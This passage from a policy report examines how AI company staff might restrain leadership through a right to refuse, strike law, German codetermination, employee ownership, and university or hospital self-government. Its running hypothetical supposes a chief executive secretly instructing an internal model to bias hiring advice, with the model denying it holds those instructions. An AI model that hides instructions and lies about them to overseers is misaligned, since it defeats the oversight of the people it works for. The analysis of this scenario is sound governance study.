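A voluntary agreement could cover all four demands. The Rockstar proposal, for instance, would have given staff bargaining over pay and a right to be consulted on layoffs and the company's use of AI. However, British courts will not normally enforce a collective agreement unless it states in writing that it is legally binding. But individual terms of the agreement can become part of each employee's contract, so an employee who used a right to refuse work could be able to enforce it, while a promise to create an ethics body might depend on Google's goodwill. Staff have some reason to want that promise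 to be legally binding, since the ethics board that DeepMind secured when Google bought it in 2014 came to nothing.

### A right to refuse

The right to refuse is the most modest of the four demands and probably the easiest for Google to grant, but deciding what it covers is hard. An engineer who installs a model for a military customer is plainly taking part in the military's work. A researcher who improves the general version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, is also taking part, though less directly, since the customer uses that version too. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that even Israel's administrative use of DeepMind's AI did harm. On that view, a right to refuse would have to cover much of the laboratory's ordinary research.

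Britain's Abortion Act 1967, which lets medical staff with a conscientious objection refuse to participate in abortions, raised a similar question. In Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan (2014), two senior midwives argued that this right also covered supervising colleagues who carried out the treatment. The Supreme Court disagreed and limited the right to people with a hands-on part. If a court read a DeepMind clause in the same way, the clause would protect the engineer but not the researcher.

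Even a broad right would not give staff a veto. It would let the two engineers in the hypothetical case keep their jobs after refusing, but the chief executive could then ask a third. Each refusal would at least mean that one more person knew about the order. Enough refusals could significantly delay a project that needs hundreds of specialists.

### What British strike law allows

A union in Britain can call a strike without being recognised, but it must ballot the members concerned, by post or another lawful method, and give the employer ten days' notice. The 2025 Act repeals, from a date that ministers choose, the rule that at least half of the members entitled to vote in a strike ballot must do so. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* describes this threshold, which does not apply to votes on recognition.

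The law protects a union from being sued by the employer over a strike only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about certain employment matters, such as terms and conditions, the allocation of work among employees, or union recognition. The DeepMind unions could therefore strike for recognition or higher pay, but a strike to end a military contract would probably be unlawful. Google could ask a court to stop it, and employees who took part could lose their protection against dismissal.

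The dispute at DeepMind closely resembles BBC v Hearn, a 1977 case in which a broadcasting union planned to stop the BBC transmitting a football final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

This suggests that a strike for a right to refuse would be safer than a strike against the contracts. But in Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by asking for a new term of employment. Parliament also tightened the test that year. DeepMind staff could reply that a right to refuse would really change the work they have to do. That argument is respectable, but a court might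 decide that their main purpose was to end the contracts.

Some DeepMind staff have considered a "research strike", in which they would stop doing work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini but carry on with the rest of their jobs. British law, unlike American law, can protect this partial refusal as industrial action short of a strike if the union holds a proper ballot and the dispute qualifies. The employer may still refuse to accept partial work and withhold all pay. Union members who start a research strike without their union's backing generally lose the right to claim unfair dismissal, so Britain protects a small group that walks out on its own less than the United States does.

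Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer and union organiser who resigned in October 2026, thinks staff should have stopped working that year. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she used sick leave and holiday to stop work on her own after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April. She told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that companies cannot afford strikes, though she did not think one was close. A research strike would put pressure on Google more slowly than a strike by the people who maintain its systems. It could delay the next version of Gemini, but a military customer could keep using the current one.

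## Codetermination: employee seats on the board and works councils

If the unions at Google DeepMind win recognition, Google will have to negotiate with them over pay, but its leaders will still decide on military contracts among themselves. Codetermination would include staff representatives in making such decisions. It gives employees a legal right to take part in running a company, through seats on its board, a works council, or both. Germany has one of the strongest systems, and most proposals for other countries borrow from it.

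The case for giving employees board seats rests on the board's power to dismiss the chief executive and on the information directors receive. An employee director may hear of a decision while the board can still change it, whereas a union often learns of it when the company announces it. Employee directors also know things that other directors don't. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a research review from the American think tank EPI, quotes a French employee director who said that shareholders' representatives "live in their bubble" and were often taken aback by basic facts about the work. At an AI company, an engineer on the board might see that a safety test had been a formality when a banker would not.

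Codetermination has also checked dangerous private power. In 1948 the Allies gave workers half the board seats at large German coal, iron and steel companies. As EPI recounts, industrialists in these sectors had bankrolled the Nazis and armed Germany in both world wars, and the Allies wanted to stop that from happening again. This is probably the closest precedent for using staff to restrain leaders whose products could do great harm, but it took a military occupation to impose it. German unions campaigned for decades to extend full parity to the rest of the economy, and in 1976 they got a weaker version.

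### Employee seats on German boards

A large German company has two boards. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board, which includes employees, appoints and oversees the members of the management board and can dismiss them.

Germany's *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) gives staff one-third of the supervisory board seats in companies with more than 500 employees. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) raises their share to half in companies with more than 2,000. Board size under the 1976 act depends on the number of employees, so a company with 5,000 has 12 seats and one with more than 20,000 has 20.

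On a 20-seat board, seven of the ten staff representatives must work for the company, and the other three represent trade unions. One of the seven must come from the executive staff, a category of senior managers, and these managers propose the candidates for that seat. The workforce elects all ten, usually through delegates in a company of this size. The company may not penalise the representatives or hold back their careers because of their work on the board.

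Suppose a German AI company with a 20-seat supervisory board wants to release a model that all ten staff representatives consider unsafe, and the release needs the board's approval. The ten shareholder representatives vote for the release and the staff representatives vote against it, so the vote is tied. The board votes again on the same question and ties again. The chair then gets a second vote and uses it to approve the release, 11 to 10.

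The staff side cannot avoid this by electing a friendly chair. A candidate needs two-thirds of the board, or 14 votes, to become chair in the first round. If nobody reaches that threshold, the shareholder representatives choose the chair alone and the staff side chooses the vice-chair, who has no casting vote. The shareholders can also win 11 to 9 without their extra vote if the senior manager in the staff group sides with the executives.

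The same arithmetic gives staff considerable influence when the shareholder side is divided. If one shareholder representative shares the staff's concerns and votes with them, the board rejects the release 11 to 9. On an American board without employee directors, that dissenter would need to persuade a majority of the other directors.

Dismissing a chief executive takes longer. The first vote requires 14 of the board's 20 votes. If it fails, a four-person committee with two members from each side has up to a month to make a proposal, after which 11 votes are enough. If that vote also fails, the chair has two votes in a third round. If all ten staff representatives voted for dismissal, they would need the support of four shareholder representatives in the first vote, but only one in the second. German company law also requires good cause for dismissal, such as a serious breach of duty.

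All this applies only to matters that reach the supervisory board, which is barred from running the company. The board or the company's articles list the types of transaction that need the board's approval, and employee directors with one ally could vote to add model releases to that list. The hidden instruction in the hypothetical case would not appear on any agenda. However, German law lets a single supervisory board member require the executives to report to the whole board, so an employee director who had heard a rumour could ask about it, though the duty of secrecy might stop them from telling colleagues the answer.

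SAP, the business software company, has operated under this system for decades, and staff representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board. At a meeting in 2006, about nine in ten of the employees who voted opposed setting up a works council, and SAP got its first one that year only after a few union members had gone to court. SAP later became a European Company, a legal form that lets a business negotiate its own codetermination rules, and planned a smaller board without a separate election for union nominees. Two unions sued, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SAP had to keep that election. SAP does not train frontier models, but its history shows that a large technology company can operate with staff on its board, and that a statutory right can remain in force when management tries to reduce it.

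These board rules apply only to companies with a German legal form, so they would not cover an American AI company. They might cover its German subsidiary, but the subsidiary's board would have no authority over the parent in California. The 1976 law also exempts companies that directly and essentially pursue scientific aims. A company that sells chatbots would have trouble claiming this exemption, though a nonprofit laboratory might qualify.

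### What a works council can block

Works councils operate below board level. Employees can elect one at any German workplace with at least five permanent staff, including the local office of an American company. The Works Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version, gives councils three types of rights, which differ in strength.

A works council's weakest right is the right to information. The employer must give the council the information it needs for its duties in good time, including any plans to use AI in working procedures. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the employer can't argue that the council could manage without one.

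Consultation goes further, because the employer must discuss its plans with the council while the plans can still change. For instance, the employer must consult the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without consultation is void. But after listening to the council's objections, the employer can generally go ahead.

The employer needs the works council's consent on certain subjects, including working hours, bonus schemes, accident prevention and technical devices that monitor employees. Meta's programme to train AI on recordings of how staff use their computers would almost certainly need consent in a German office. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation committee decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, who votes only if the others are tied. The council can therefore delay a measure that needs its consent, but the neutral chair may eventually approve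 it. Staff are still in a better position here than on the supervisory board, where the shareholders' chair breaks the tie.

These rights would apply to part of the hypothetical case. Guidelines for selecting whom to hire, transfer or dismiss need the council's approval, even if AI helped to draft them. An instruction that biased a model's hiring advice could well count as such a guideline, and a council that learned of the instruction could demand its withdrawal. The council would have no similar right over the model's advice on research priorities or security.

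Product and strategy decisions do not need the works council's consent. Management discusses them mainly with the economic committee, which the English version of the Act calls the finance committee. In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the works council appoints the committee's three to seven members. Management must meet the committee monthly and inform it about the company's finances, production and investment programmes, new working methods and possible takeovers. An AI company would probably have to discuss a plan to automate its research with the committee. But it could withhold documents that risked disclosing trade secrets, which might include much of what the committee wanted to see. A dispute about information can go to conciliation, but the committee has no vote on the plan.

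The Act makes the same division when a company reorganises. The employer must consult the council about closures, mergers and entirely new working methods, and try to agree on how to proceed. If they cannot agree, conciliators can impose compensation for employees who lose out, but they cannot forbid the change. This resembles the American rule that an employer must bargain over the effects of a business decision but not the decision itself. The works council may not call a strike or interfere in management. A union can strike, but normally only over a collective agreement.

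The law draws this line because it separates the owners' right to choose what the business does from their power over the people who work in it. That makes sense for a furniture factory, where a bad choice of product mostly hurts the owners and staff, but it leaves a gap at an AI company, where the worst effects of a release might fall on people who are neither.

### What researchers have measured

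Economists long worried that employee directors would use their votes to raise wages, and that owners would respond by investing less. A German reform provided a good test. Until August 1994, stock corporations of any size generally had to give employees a third of their supervisory board seats. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones remained covered unless they were family companies.

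Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded before the reform with those founded after it. The older group might differ simply because of its age, so they also compared the same age groups among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. They found no effect on wages or on labour's share of income. Investment did not fall, and may have risen.

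The direction of the effect on capital is more certain than its size. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarizes an early version of *Labor in the Boardroom*, reported that companies with employee directors had 40 to 50% larger long-term capital stocks. The abstract of the later version says only that shared governance "if anything, increases capital formation". An early abstract also reported less outsourcing and no clear effect on profitability, debt levels or the cost of borrowing.

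Studies from the Nordic countries have found similar results. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer examined a Finnish law of the early 1990s that gave staff a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. They compared affected companies with similar unaffected ones, before and after the change. EPI reports at most small gains in job security and company performance, with no clear effect on wages. In Norway, Blandhol and colleagues found that people in companies with employee directors earned more, but mostly because these companies were larger and more unionised. Estimates of the wage effect in the recent studies are around 1 or 2%, and the true effect could well be zero.

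Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, reviewed this research and concluded that codetermination has zero or small positive effects on workers and companies. They also tracked countries before and after reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and found no effect on aggregate economic outcomes. Their first explanation for the weak results is that the laws "convey little authority to workers". They add that staff in countries with these laws already tended to have plenty of informal influence, and that unions and collective bargaining may affect how the laws work.

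These results are useful evidence against the claim that employee directors ruin companies, but much weaker evidence on whether they can restrain a chief executive. The German study covered mostly small companies where staff held a third of the seats, which means one person on a board of three. EPI notes that credible causal evidence on full parity is still scarce. The studies also measured outcomes such as average wages and investment, which would barely change if employee directors stopped one disastrous order among a thousand companies.

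Interviews with employee directors give more direct evidence of their influence, and suggest that they have little say over strategy. Fewer than 5% of those surveyed in Finland reported any influence over strategy, production, outsourcing or investment, according to EPI. One said that management had already made its decisions by the time he or she heard of them. A French director had not overturned any votes since first being elected in 1999. In Sweden, employee directors took little part in strategy discussions but were very active on working conditions, where over 90% of directors said they had a large impact.

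This might reflect weakness, since a minority that always loses has little reason to fight. But many of the directors also thought that running the company was management's job. An Austrian representative said of management's work, "I don't interfere with that". A board seat lets such a person question a chief executive but doesn't make them want to. At Volkswagen, staff representatives hold unusual power, which raises the further problem of what they use it for.

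Some evidence suggests that executives show more restraint where staff hold half the board seats. American Compass, a conservative think tank, cites research finding that German companies with equal representation make fewer and better acquisitions and have steadier profits than those without it. Chief executives often overreach through acquisitions, so this evidence is more relevant to checking leaders than evidence about wages. However, equal representation applies only to companies with more than 2,000 employees, and larger companies may be steadier for other reasons. The finding also may not extend to secret uses of a model, which, unlike acquisitions, don't have to go through the board.

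### Proposals for American and British companies

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2018 would let employees elect some of the directors of American companies. Senator Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would bar a company from listing its shares on a national exchange unless employees elected at least a third of its directors. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would require 40% at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, listed or not. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 45%, with a revenue threshold of $100 million. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

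Baldwin's bill would apply to Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, but not to OpenAI until it also listed. Warren's bill would already cover OpenAI.

American Compass thinks the senators would give staff too much power. It proposes one or two employee directors, initially at the largest companies, and only where staff have first formed a union or a works council. It also suggests giving employees a voting seat on the committee that selects directors and senior executives. That seat could help staff restrain a chief executive more than an extra vote on the full board would. The proposal would also require a change to section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act. Congress wrote that section to stop employers from setting up unions they control, but it also outlaws many non-union works councils.

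The most recent proposal is *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which the Spanish government set up. Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI put it online in June 2026. It calls for employees to hold a third of board seats at companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half at larger ones. The committee argues that employees should consent to the strategic decisions that govern their lives, and that their ethical judgement is especially valuable as AI develops.

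On a board of 12, the plans would have these results:

| Proposal | Staff directors | Other directors needed for a majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| American Compass | 1 or 2 | 6 or 5 |
| Baldwin | 4 | 3 |
| Warren | 5 | 2 |
| Sanders | 6 | 1 |
| Spanish committee | 6 | 1 |

Six of 12 board seats would give staff more power in Delaware than in Germany. A Delaware chair has no casting vote unless the company's own rules provide one, so a motion that ties 6 to 6 fails. If the staff directors voted together, they could block a release that needed board approval. But they would need one more vote to dismiss a chief executive, because that motion would fail in a tie too. They also could not stop what the chief executive does without asking the board.

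Warren's rule would conflict with Anthropic's existing structure. On a board of 12, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's majority would be seven directors and staff would elect the other five, leaving no seats for the founders and other stockholders. Congress would have to decide which group gave up seats. If the trust kept its majority, staff directors could become its best source of information about the company, though they could not outvote it.

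At Alphabet, the 1,200 or so people in the proposed DeepMind bargaining unit would be less than 1% of the employees electing directors. Sales staff and data-centre technicians might reasonably choose directors who cared most about layoffs. A law meant to give AI researchers a say would need to reserve a seat for them, or put employee directors on the boards of both the AI subsidiary and its parent.

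Strine, Kovvali and Williams (2022), in *Lifting Labor's Voice*, doubt that board seats would work by themselves in the United States. Strine was chief justice of Delaware, whose law governs most of these companies. The three argue that codetermination in Europe "culminates, and does not begin, with board representation", and that employee directors there rely on works councils, stronger unions and company law that obliges every director to consider more than shareholders' returns.

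They would first require large companies to respect the interests of workers and others affected by the business, and to publish more about how they treat these groups. The board committee that sets executives' pay would become a workforce committee, responsible for pay and conditions across the company and with the power to set up works councils. The first step would add little at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose directors must already weigh a public purpose. A workforce committee would be new, and a works council reporting to it would give staff a regular route to the board. But the committee's remit would be employment, so it might never hear about a dangerous use of a model.

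In 1977, Britain's Bullock committee recommended that unions and shareholders choose equal numbers of directors at large companies, alongside a smaller group of independent directors, but no government enacted the proposal. Since 2018, the corporate governance code for large listed companies has offered three ways to hear from staff: a director from the workforce, an advisory panel, or an existing outside director responsible for hearing from staff. A company may instead explain why it has done something else. The code would not help DeepMind's staff, because the company has an American parent.

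The American plans all predate ChatGPT and select companies by size or stock-market listing, with no special rule for AI companies. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work addresses AI, but mainly as something employers use on their workers. Besides board seats, it wants works councils to be able to veto the introduction of AI systems that affect work. For companies that operate across the EU, it would extend this veto to the European Works Council, which now has only rights to information and consultation. Neither its works council proposal nor its board proposal names an AI company.

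Even so, this veto fits the hypothetical case better than any of the board plans. The internal model advises on hiring and research, so it affects work, and the company might need the council's approval before changing the model's instructions. The veto would not extend to selling the same model to an army. The proposal is for Spain and the EU, so it would not protect researchers in San Francisco or London, where much of the work on frontier models takes place.

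## Employee ownership and the power to remove the chief executive

Staff who hold half the seats on a German supervisory board still need a shareholder's vote to dismiss the chief executive. Employee ownership could remove that dependence by making the chief executive answerable to the staff. The argument for it is that leaders have to consider the staff's reaction before giving an order if the staff can dismiss them. Under weaker rights, a chief executive can listen politely to a works council, wait out a strike or withhold information from an awkward employee director, and still be in charge.

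Supporters can also point out that guardians elected by staff would at least answer to voters, which outside guardians may not. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. Fortune quotes the law professor Jesse Fried, who complained that the board's members could do as they liked, even if it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

Employee ownership often gives staff no power to remove the chief executive. A company can grant that power, a share of the profits or votes at shareholder meetings without granting the others. A cooperative member with a few thousand euros at stake may therefore have more say in choosing the chief executive than an engineer with $5 million in non-voting stock, who has no control over the company.

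### The John Lewis Partnership

The John Lewis Partnership runs department stores and the Waitrose supermarkets in Britain, and has more than 70,000 employees, whom it calls Partners. Its founder, John Spedan Lewis, gave up the business through two trust settlements. The first, in 1929, directed profits to the employees, and the second, in 1950, passed ultimate control to a trust company (John Lewis Partnership, 2025). Staff receive a bonus in years when the business can afford one, but none of them personally owns shares to vote or sell.

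John Lewis staff get their power from the Partnership Council, which they elect. The council chooses three of the trust company's five directors, according to the John Lewis Partnership (2022). The other two are the chair of the business and a deputy whom the chair appoints. The chair also appoints the next chair, so the staff do not choose their leader.

They can dismiss a chair, though. The council can pass a "resolution upon the constitution" by a two-thirds majority if it judges that the chair has failed in the job or is no longer suitable for it. On a full council of 61, that takes 41 votes, so 21 members can block a dismissal.

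In recent years, the council came closest to using this power in 2023, under Sharon White. The business had lost £234 million and paid no bonus, and White was exploring the sale of a minority stake to raise between £1 billion and £2 billion. Personnel Today reported that 85% of staff surveyed that March were not confident that the company could deliver its strategy.

In May the council voted on a motion of confidence in the Partnership's progress under White over the past year, and on another supporting her to take the business forward. The Grocer reports that 55 members took part. They rejected the first and passed the second. The council's president said members had backed White "to progress the partnership in relation to its purpose, principles and rules". Neither vote could have removed her, since that would have taken a separate resolution.

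White announced in October 2023 that she would not seek a second term, and Jason Tarry, formerly of the supermarket chain Tesco, replaced her in September 2024. The Partnership also dropped its plan to sell a stake. The council's criticism may have contributed to both outcomes, but so may the losses. Staff representatives had a more direct power over the stake sale than dismissal. The sale required a constitutional change, which needed the trustees' agreement and then a council vote, according to Retail Gazette's *John Lewis Partnership trustees could block dilution plans* (2023).

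Two features of this system would suit an AI company. The council routinely votes on the chair's leadership twice a year, so nobody has to risk their career by calling for a vote. According to the John Lewis Partnership, the constitution also provides for a staff magazine, independent of management, that prints employees' letters on any subject. However, everything the council judged in 2023 was already public. The loss was in the accounts, and every employee had noticed the missing bonus. A hidden instruction to an internal model would not have appeared in the accounts or the magazine.

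### Mondragon and the failure of Fagor

At Mondragon, a group of about 80 worker cooperatives based in Spain's Basque Country, staff have a say in both choosing and removing their leaders. Each member pays in capital and has one vote in their cooperative's general assembly, regardless of pay or seniority. The assembly elects a governing council from among the members, and the council appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. If the council fails to act, the assembly can replace it. A separate social council advises on pay and conditions.

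Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made fridges and washing machines, was the oldest cooperative in the group. In 2005 it borrowed heavily to buy Brandt, a French competitor. Spain's housing market collapsed a few years later, and so did demand for new kitchens. Members accepted pay cuts, and the other cooperatives put in large sums to keep Fagor going. Fagor replaced its chief executive in 2013, but that autumn the other cooperatives refused to lend it more money, and it filed for insolvency.

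Many members had savings in Fagor as well as jobs, so they had a strong reason to watch their managers. The governing council could dismiss management, but Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria, who studied Fagor's governance, found that council members often lacked the training to challenge executives' plans. Council members also relied on those executives for information, which left them poorly equipped to decide when to dismiss them.

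Mondragon found work in other cooperatives for many of the members who lost their jobs. But most of Fagor's roughly 5,600 employees were not members. Workers at its foreign subsidiaries never had a vote on the strategy that put them out of work. AI companies that gave employees a vote but excluded contractors would create a similar division.

AI researchers would probably judge a model release better than Fagor's council judged an acquisition, because models are their field. But their expertise would not help them judge an order that only four people had seen.

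### Shares without control at United Airlines and Huawei

In 1994 pilots, machinists and non-union staff at United Airlines gave up pay and benefits worth almost $5 billion in return for 55% of the company's stock. The flight attendants did not take part. Although employees held most of the stock, the agreement gave them only three of the 12 board seats, so their directors could not dismiss the chief executive without votes from other directors.

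The unions still had considerable influence over who ran the airline. Their opposition helped keep its president, John Edwardson, from becoming chief executive in 1998. In October 2001 James Goodwin, who had got the job instead, warned staff that United could perish within a year. Union leaders demanded his removal, and the board replaced him within weeks.

This is one of the clearer cases of staff helping to remove the head of a large company, but the dispute was about the airline's survival and its treatment of employees. The owners were already divided over pay. In the summer of 2000, pilots negotiating a new contract refused overtime, and United cancelled thousands of flights. The airline filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the employees' stock lost nearly all its value. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar who studies ownership, considers conflicts of interest among staff the main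 drawback of employee ownership.

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, describes itself as wholly owned by its employees. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1% of the parent company, and a trade union committee holds the rest. In *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued that employees have a contract for a share of the profits. These "virtual shares" carry no votes in the parent company, and employees generally have to give them up when they leave. Balding and Clarke found no sign that employees controlled the union committee. They added that if the committee worked like other Chinese unions, it would answer to a state-run federation, and Huawei might in effect belong to the state.

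Huawei replied that the union committee was only a legal vehicle, used because Chinese law limits how many shareholders a private company can have. It said that employees with virtual shares elect a commission of 115 representatives, which elects the board. If the elections are open, this gives employees a real vote, but Ren can veto some important decisions. There is no public record of employees using the commission to overrule him.

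### What staff at AI companies hold

No AI company in this table gives its staff the power to remove the chief executive:

| Company | Shares staff typically receive | What those shares can decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stock in OpenAI Group | No board seats, because the Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Class A and Class E | Class A votes on a minority of board seats, Class E on "certain limited matters" |
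| Google DeepMind | Alphabet Class C | Nothing in ordinary elections, because Class C has no votes |
| Meta | Class A | One vote each, against Zuckerberg's majority |
| xAI | Stock in SpaceX | Little, because Musk has control |

Owning more stock in OpenAI would not let employees elect directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board. The Foundation holds roughly 26% of the business, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft together held about 47%.

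The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares for Anthropic's seven founders at the end of September 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. By that ratio, the founders own around 10% of the company, but their special Class F share gives them 50.1% of the general vote.

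Other employees with Class A shares split the remaining 49.9% of the vote with the rest of the Class A shareholders. If they held, for example, a tenth of all Class A shares, they would have about 5% of the total vote. Their influence would double if the founders failed to agree, because the Class F votes would then be divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. But the seven founders have one vote each, so they cannot tie unless someone abstains or leaves.

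Class E is the only stock that Anthropic reserves for employees. Before the filing became public, Reuters' *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Such votes are compatible with Mowshowitz's reading that staff can side with the founders to overrule the trust.

The employees' vote also depends on the founders staying. When too few founders remain and Anthropic takes back their Class F share, it will also redeem Class E without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Employees would then lose their special vote as new leaders took over. The board would also become harder to replace. A Reuters article carried by KSL reports that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms,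 with about a third of the seats up for election at a time.

Share sales weaken any check that relies on ordinary stock. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI, which had just filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, planned an employee share sale in June 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

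An employee who sells a voting share gives up the vote. A stock market listing makes selling much easier, and most people with nearly all their wealth in one company would be sensible to sell some. Class E shares have no economic value, so employees have no financial reason to part with them. A staff vote that is meant to last should therefore come with the job, as it does at John Lewis.

### Adding a removal power

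Anthropic's staff currently have no formal say in whether Dario Amodei keeps his job. Even if the trust's appointees used their majority to dismiss him as chief executive, he would still be a director. Wang, Kerber and Dastin (2026) report in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* that Class F and Class A stockholders fill the board seats held by him and his sister Daniela. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also sits on the committee that nominates directors.

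A company could let its staff remove the chief executive directly, but an ordinary bylaw would probably not be enough. In Gorman v. Salamone (2015), a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let stockholders dismiss officers, because it intruded on the board's authority to manage the company. Delaware law allows a certificate of incorporation to assign some of the board's powers to other people. A clause in the certificate letting an elected staff council dismiss the chief executive would have a stronger legal basis, though it would be new and someone might still challenge it in court.

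Getting the clause adopted would be harder than drafting it, because the board has to propose a change to the certificate and stockholders have to approve it. At Anthropic and Meta, the people with most of the votes include the chief executive the clause would threaten. At Alphabet, the staff would need Page's and Brin's votes. OpenAI's staff would have to persuade the Foundation and the board it appoints. The best time to try may be before the company lists its shares, when it is likely to revise its certificate anyway.

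A special share would be the neatest way to give staff the power to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic has already given special powers to two single shares, Class T and Class F, so it could create a third with this power. A trust could hold the share for the staff and use it only when two-thirds of an elected council agreed. Alternatively, Anthropic could add dismissal to the matters on which Class E votes. It would then need to change the rule that ends Class E after the founders leave, or the power would end too.

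Anthropic could also let staff elect some of the trustees. In late October one of the trust's five seats was empty, and filling it with an elected trustee would give staff a voice in choosing directors. If staff elected three of the five, as at John Lewis, those trustees could keep replacing the directors who make up the board's majority until the board was willing to dismiss the chief executive. But Anthropic wants its trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so employees who own stock could not serve. Staff would have to elect outsiders, who would depend on them for information.

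In the hypothetical case, a removal power would help only if one of the two engineers told a member of the staff council. The council would then need evidence, since the chief executive would presumably deny the order and the model would deny having the instructions. It would also need rules for calling an urgent vote, because the order could be carried out in an afternoon and a body that meets twice a year might take months to respond. Dismissing the chief executive would not delete the instructions, so the clause should name an interim leader who could have them removed that day.

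A council could also dismiss a chief executive for being too careful. A leader who delays a profitable model may be less popular than one who releases it. In 2023, OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. A company could limit this risk by allowing dismissal only for a serious breach of its stated public purpose. That would make it harder to punish caution, but a chief executive accused of giving a secret order could then argue in court that the order served that purpose.

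## Professional self-government: university faculties and hospital medical staffs

A staff council that can dismiss the chief executive can only react after a bad decision. Professional self-government would instead let staff make the decisions that need expertise, while someone else still owns or runs the institution. University faculties and hospital doctors in the United States have long had this kind of authority.

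The argument for professional self-government is that executives often can't judge expert work, and outsiders depend on that work being good. A hospital's chief executive may be unable to tell whether a surgeon's patients die because of poor technique or because they were sicker to begin with, and the patients can't tell either. If the executive could overrule surgeons on how to operate, patients would be relying on someone who doesn't know how to operate and has a budget to meet. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) took a similar view of scholarship in its founding declaration of 1915, saying that the people who appoint professors have "neither competency nor moral right to intervene" in the professors' professional work.

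This makes a reasonable case for letting AI researchers decide whether a safety test is good enough, since few executives could judge that themselves. The case for giving them a say over military contracts is weaker. A researcher may know how often a model misidentifies a target, but has no special knowledge of whether a war is just. People also don't need technical expertise to see what is wrong with the secret order in the hypothetical case, though it would help them detect the order.

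### How universities divide authority

A board of trustees or regents usually has final legal authority over an American university. The best-known guide to what the board should leave to professors is the *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*, which the American Association of University Professors drafted in 1966 with two bodies representing universities and their boards. It gives the faculty primary responsibility for the curriculum, teaching methods, research, and the appointment and dismissal of colleagues. Under the statement, the board and president should overrule the faculty on these matters "only in exceptional circumstances", and should give their reasons and let the faculty respond. All three should have a voice in the budget, and the board and faculty should search for a new president together.

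Professors usually exercise their share of this authority through a faculty senate, and they elect most or all of its members. At some universities they have had a great deal of power. Administrators at two of Yeshiva University's colleges in New York testified in the 1970s that nobody had vetoed an academic initiative by the faculty since at least 1968. When the director of the university's teachers' institute proposed moving it to Brooklyn to attract students, the faculty refused, and the institute stayed in Manhattan.

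But the 1966 Statement is not law. The AAUP can publicly censure a university whose board ignores it, but can't fine the university or reverse the board's decision.

### Votes of no confidence

A university senate can pass a vote of no confidence in the president. The vote has no legal force, but about 51% of presidents leave within a year of one, according to a 2022 analysis cited in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The past month has seen a flurry of no-confidence votes*. LetsGoDU's blog post *Votes of no confidence failed or otherwise damage both the faculty* (2025), which relays figures from The Washington Post, gives the same percentage for 235 votes between 1989 and 2022. It also mentions a separate study in which 32 of 57 leaders had left within six months. Michael Nietzel and Charles Ambrose, two former university presidents who examined about 75 votes for a book, told the trade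 publication Higher Ed Dive that over half of the targets left, generally within 12 to 15 months.

If presidents typically served seven years, about one in seven would leave in any given year, so 51% is high. But faculties tend to vote against presidents who are already in trouble, and some of these presidents would have left without a vote. Whether a president leaves may also depend on more than the merits of the complaint. Banner (2025), in *Voting 'No Confidence' in the University President*, found that women were significantly more likely than men to leave office after a vote.

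Faculty opposition at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln may have led to the chancellor, Rodney Bennett, losing his job, but it did not change his decision to cut academic programmes. In autumn 2025 he proposed eliminating four, including statistics, to help close a budget gap. The statistics department thought the metrics behind the plan were flawed and invited administrators to a seminar about them. The administrators declined, according to a professor quoted in Nebraska Public Media's *UNL Faculty Senate approves historic no-confidence resolution* (2025). On 18 November the faculty senate voted no confidence in Bennett by 60 to 14, with three abstentions, the first such vote in the university's history.

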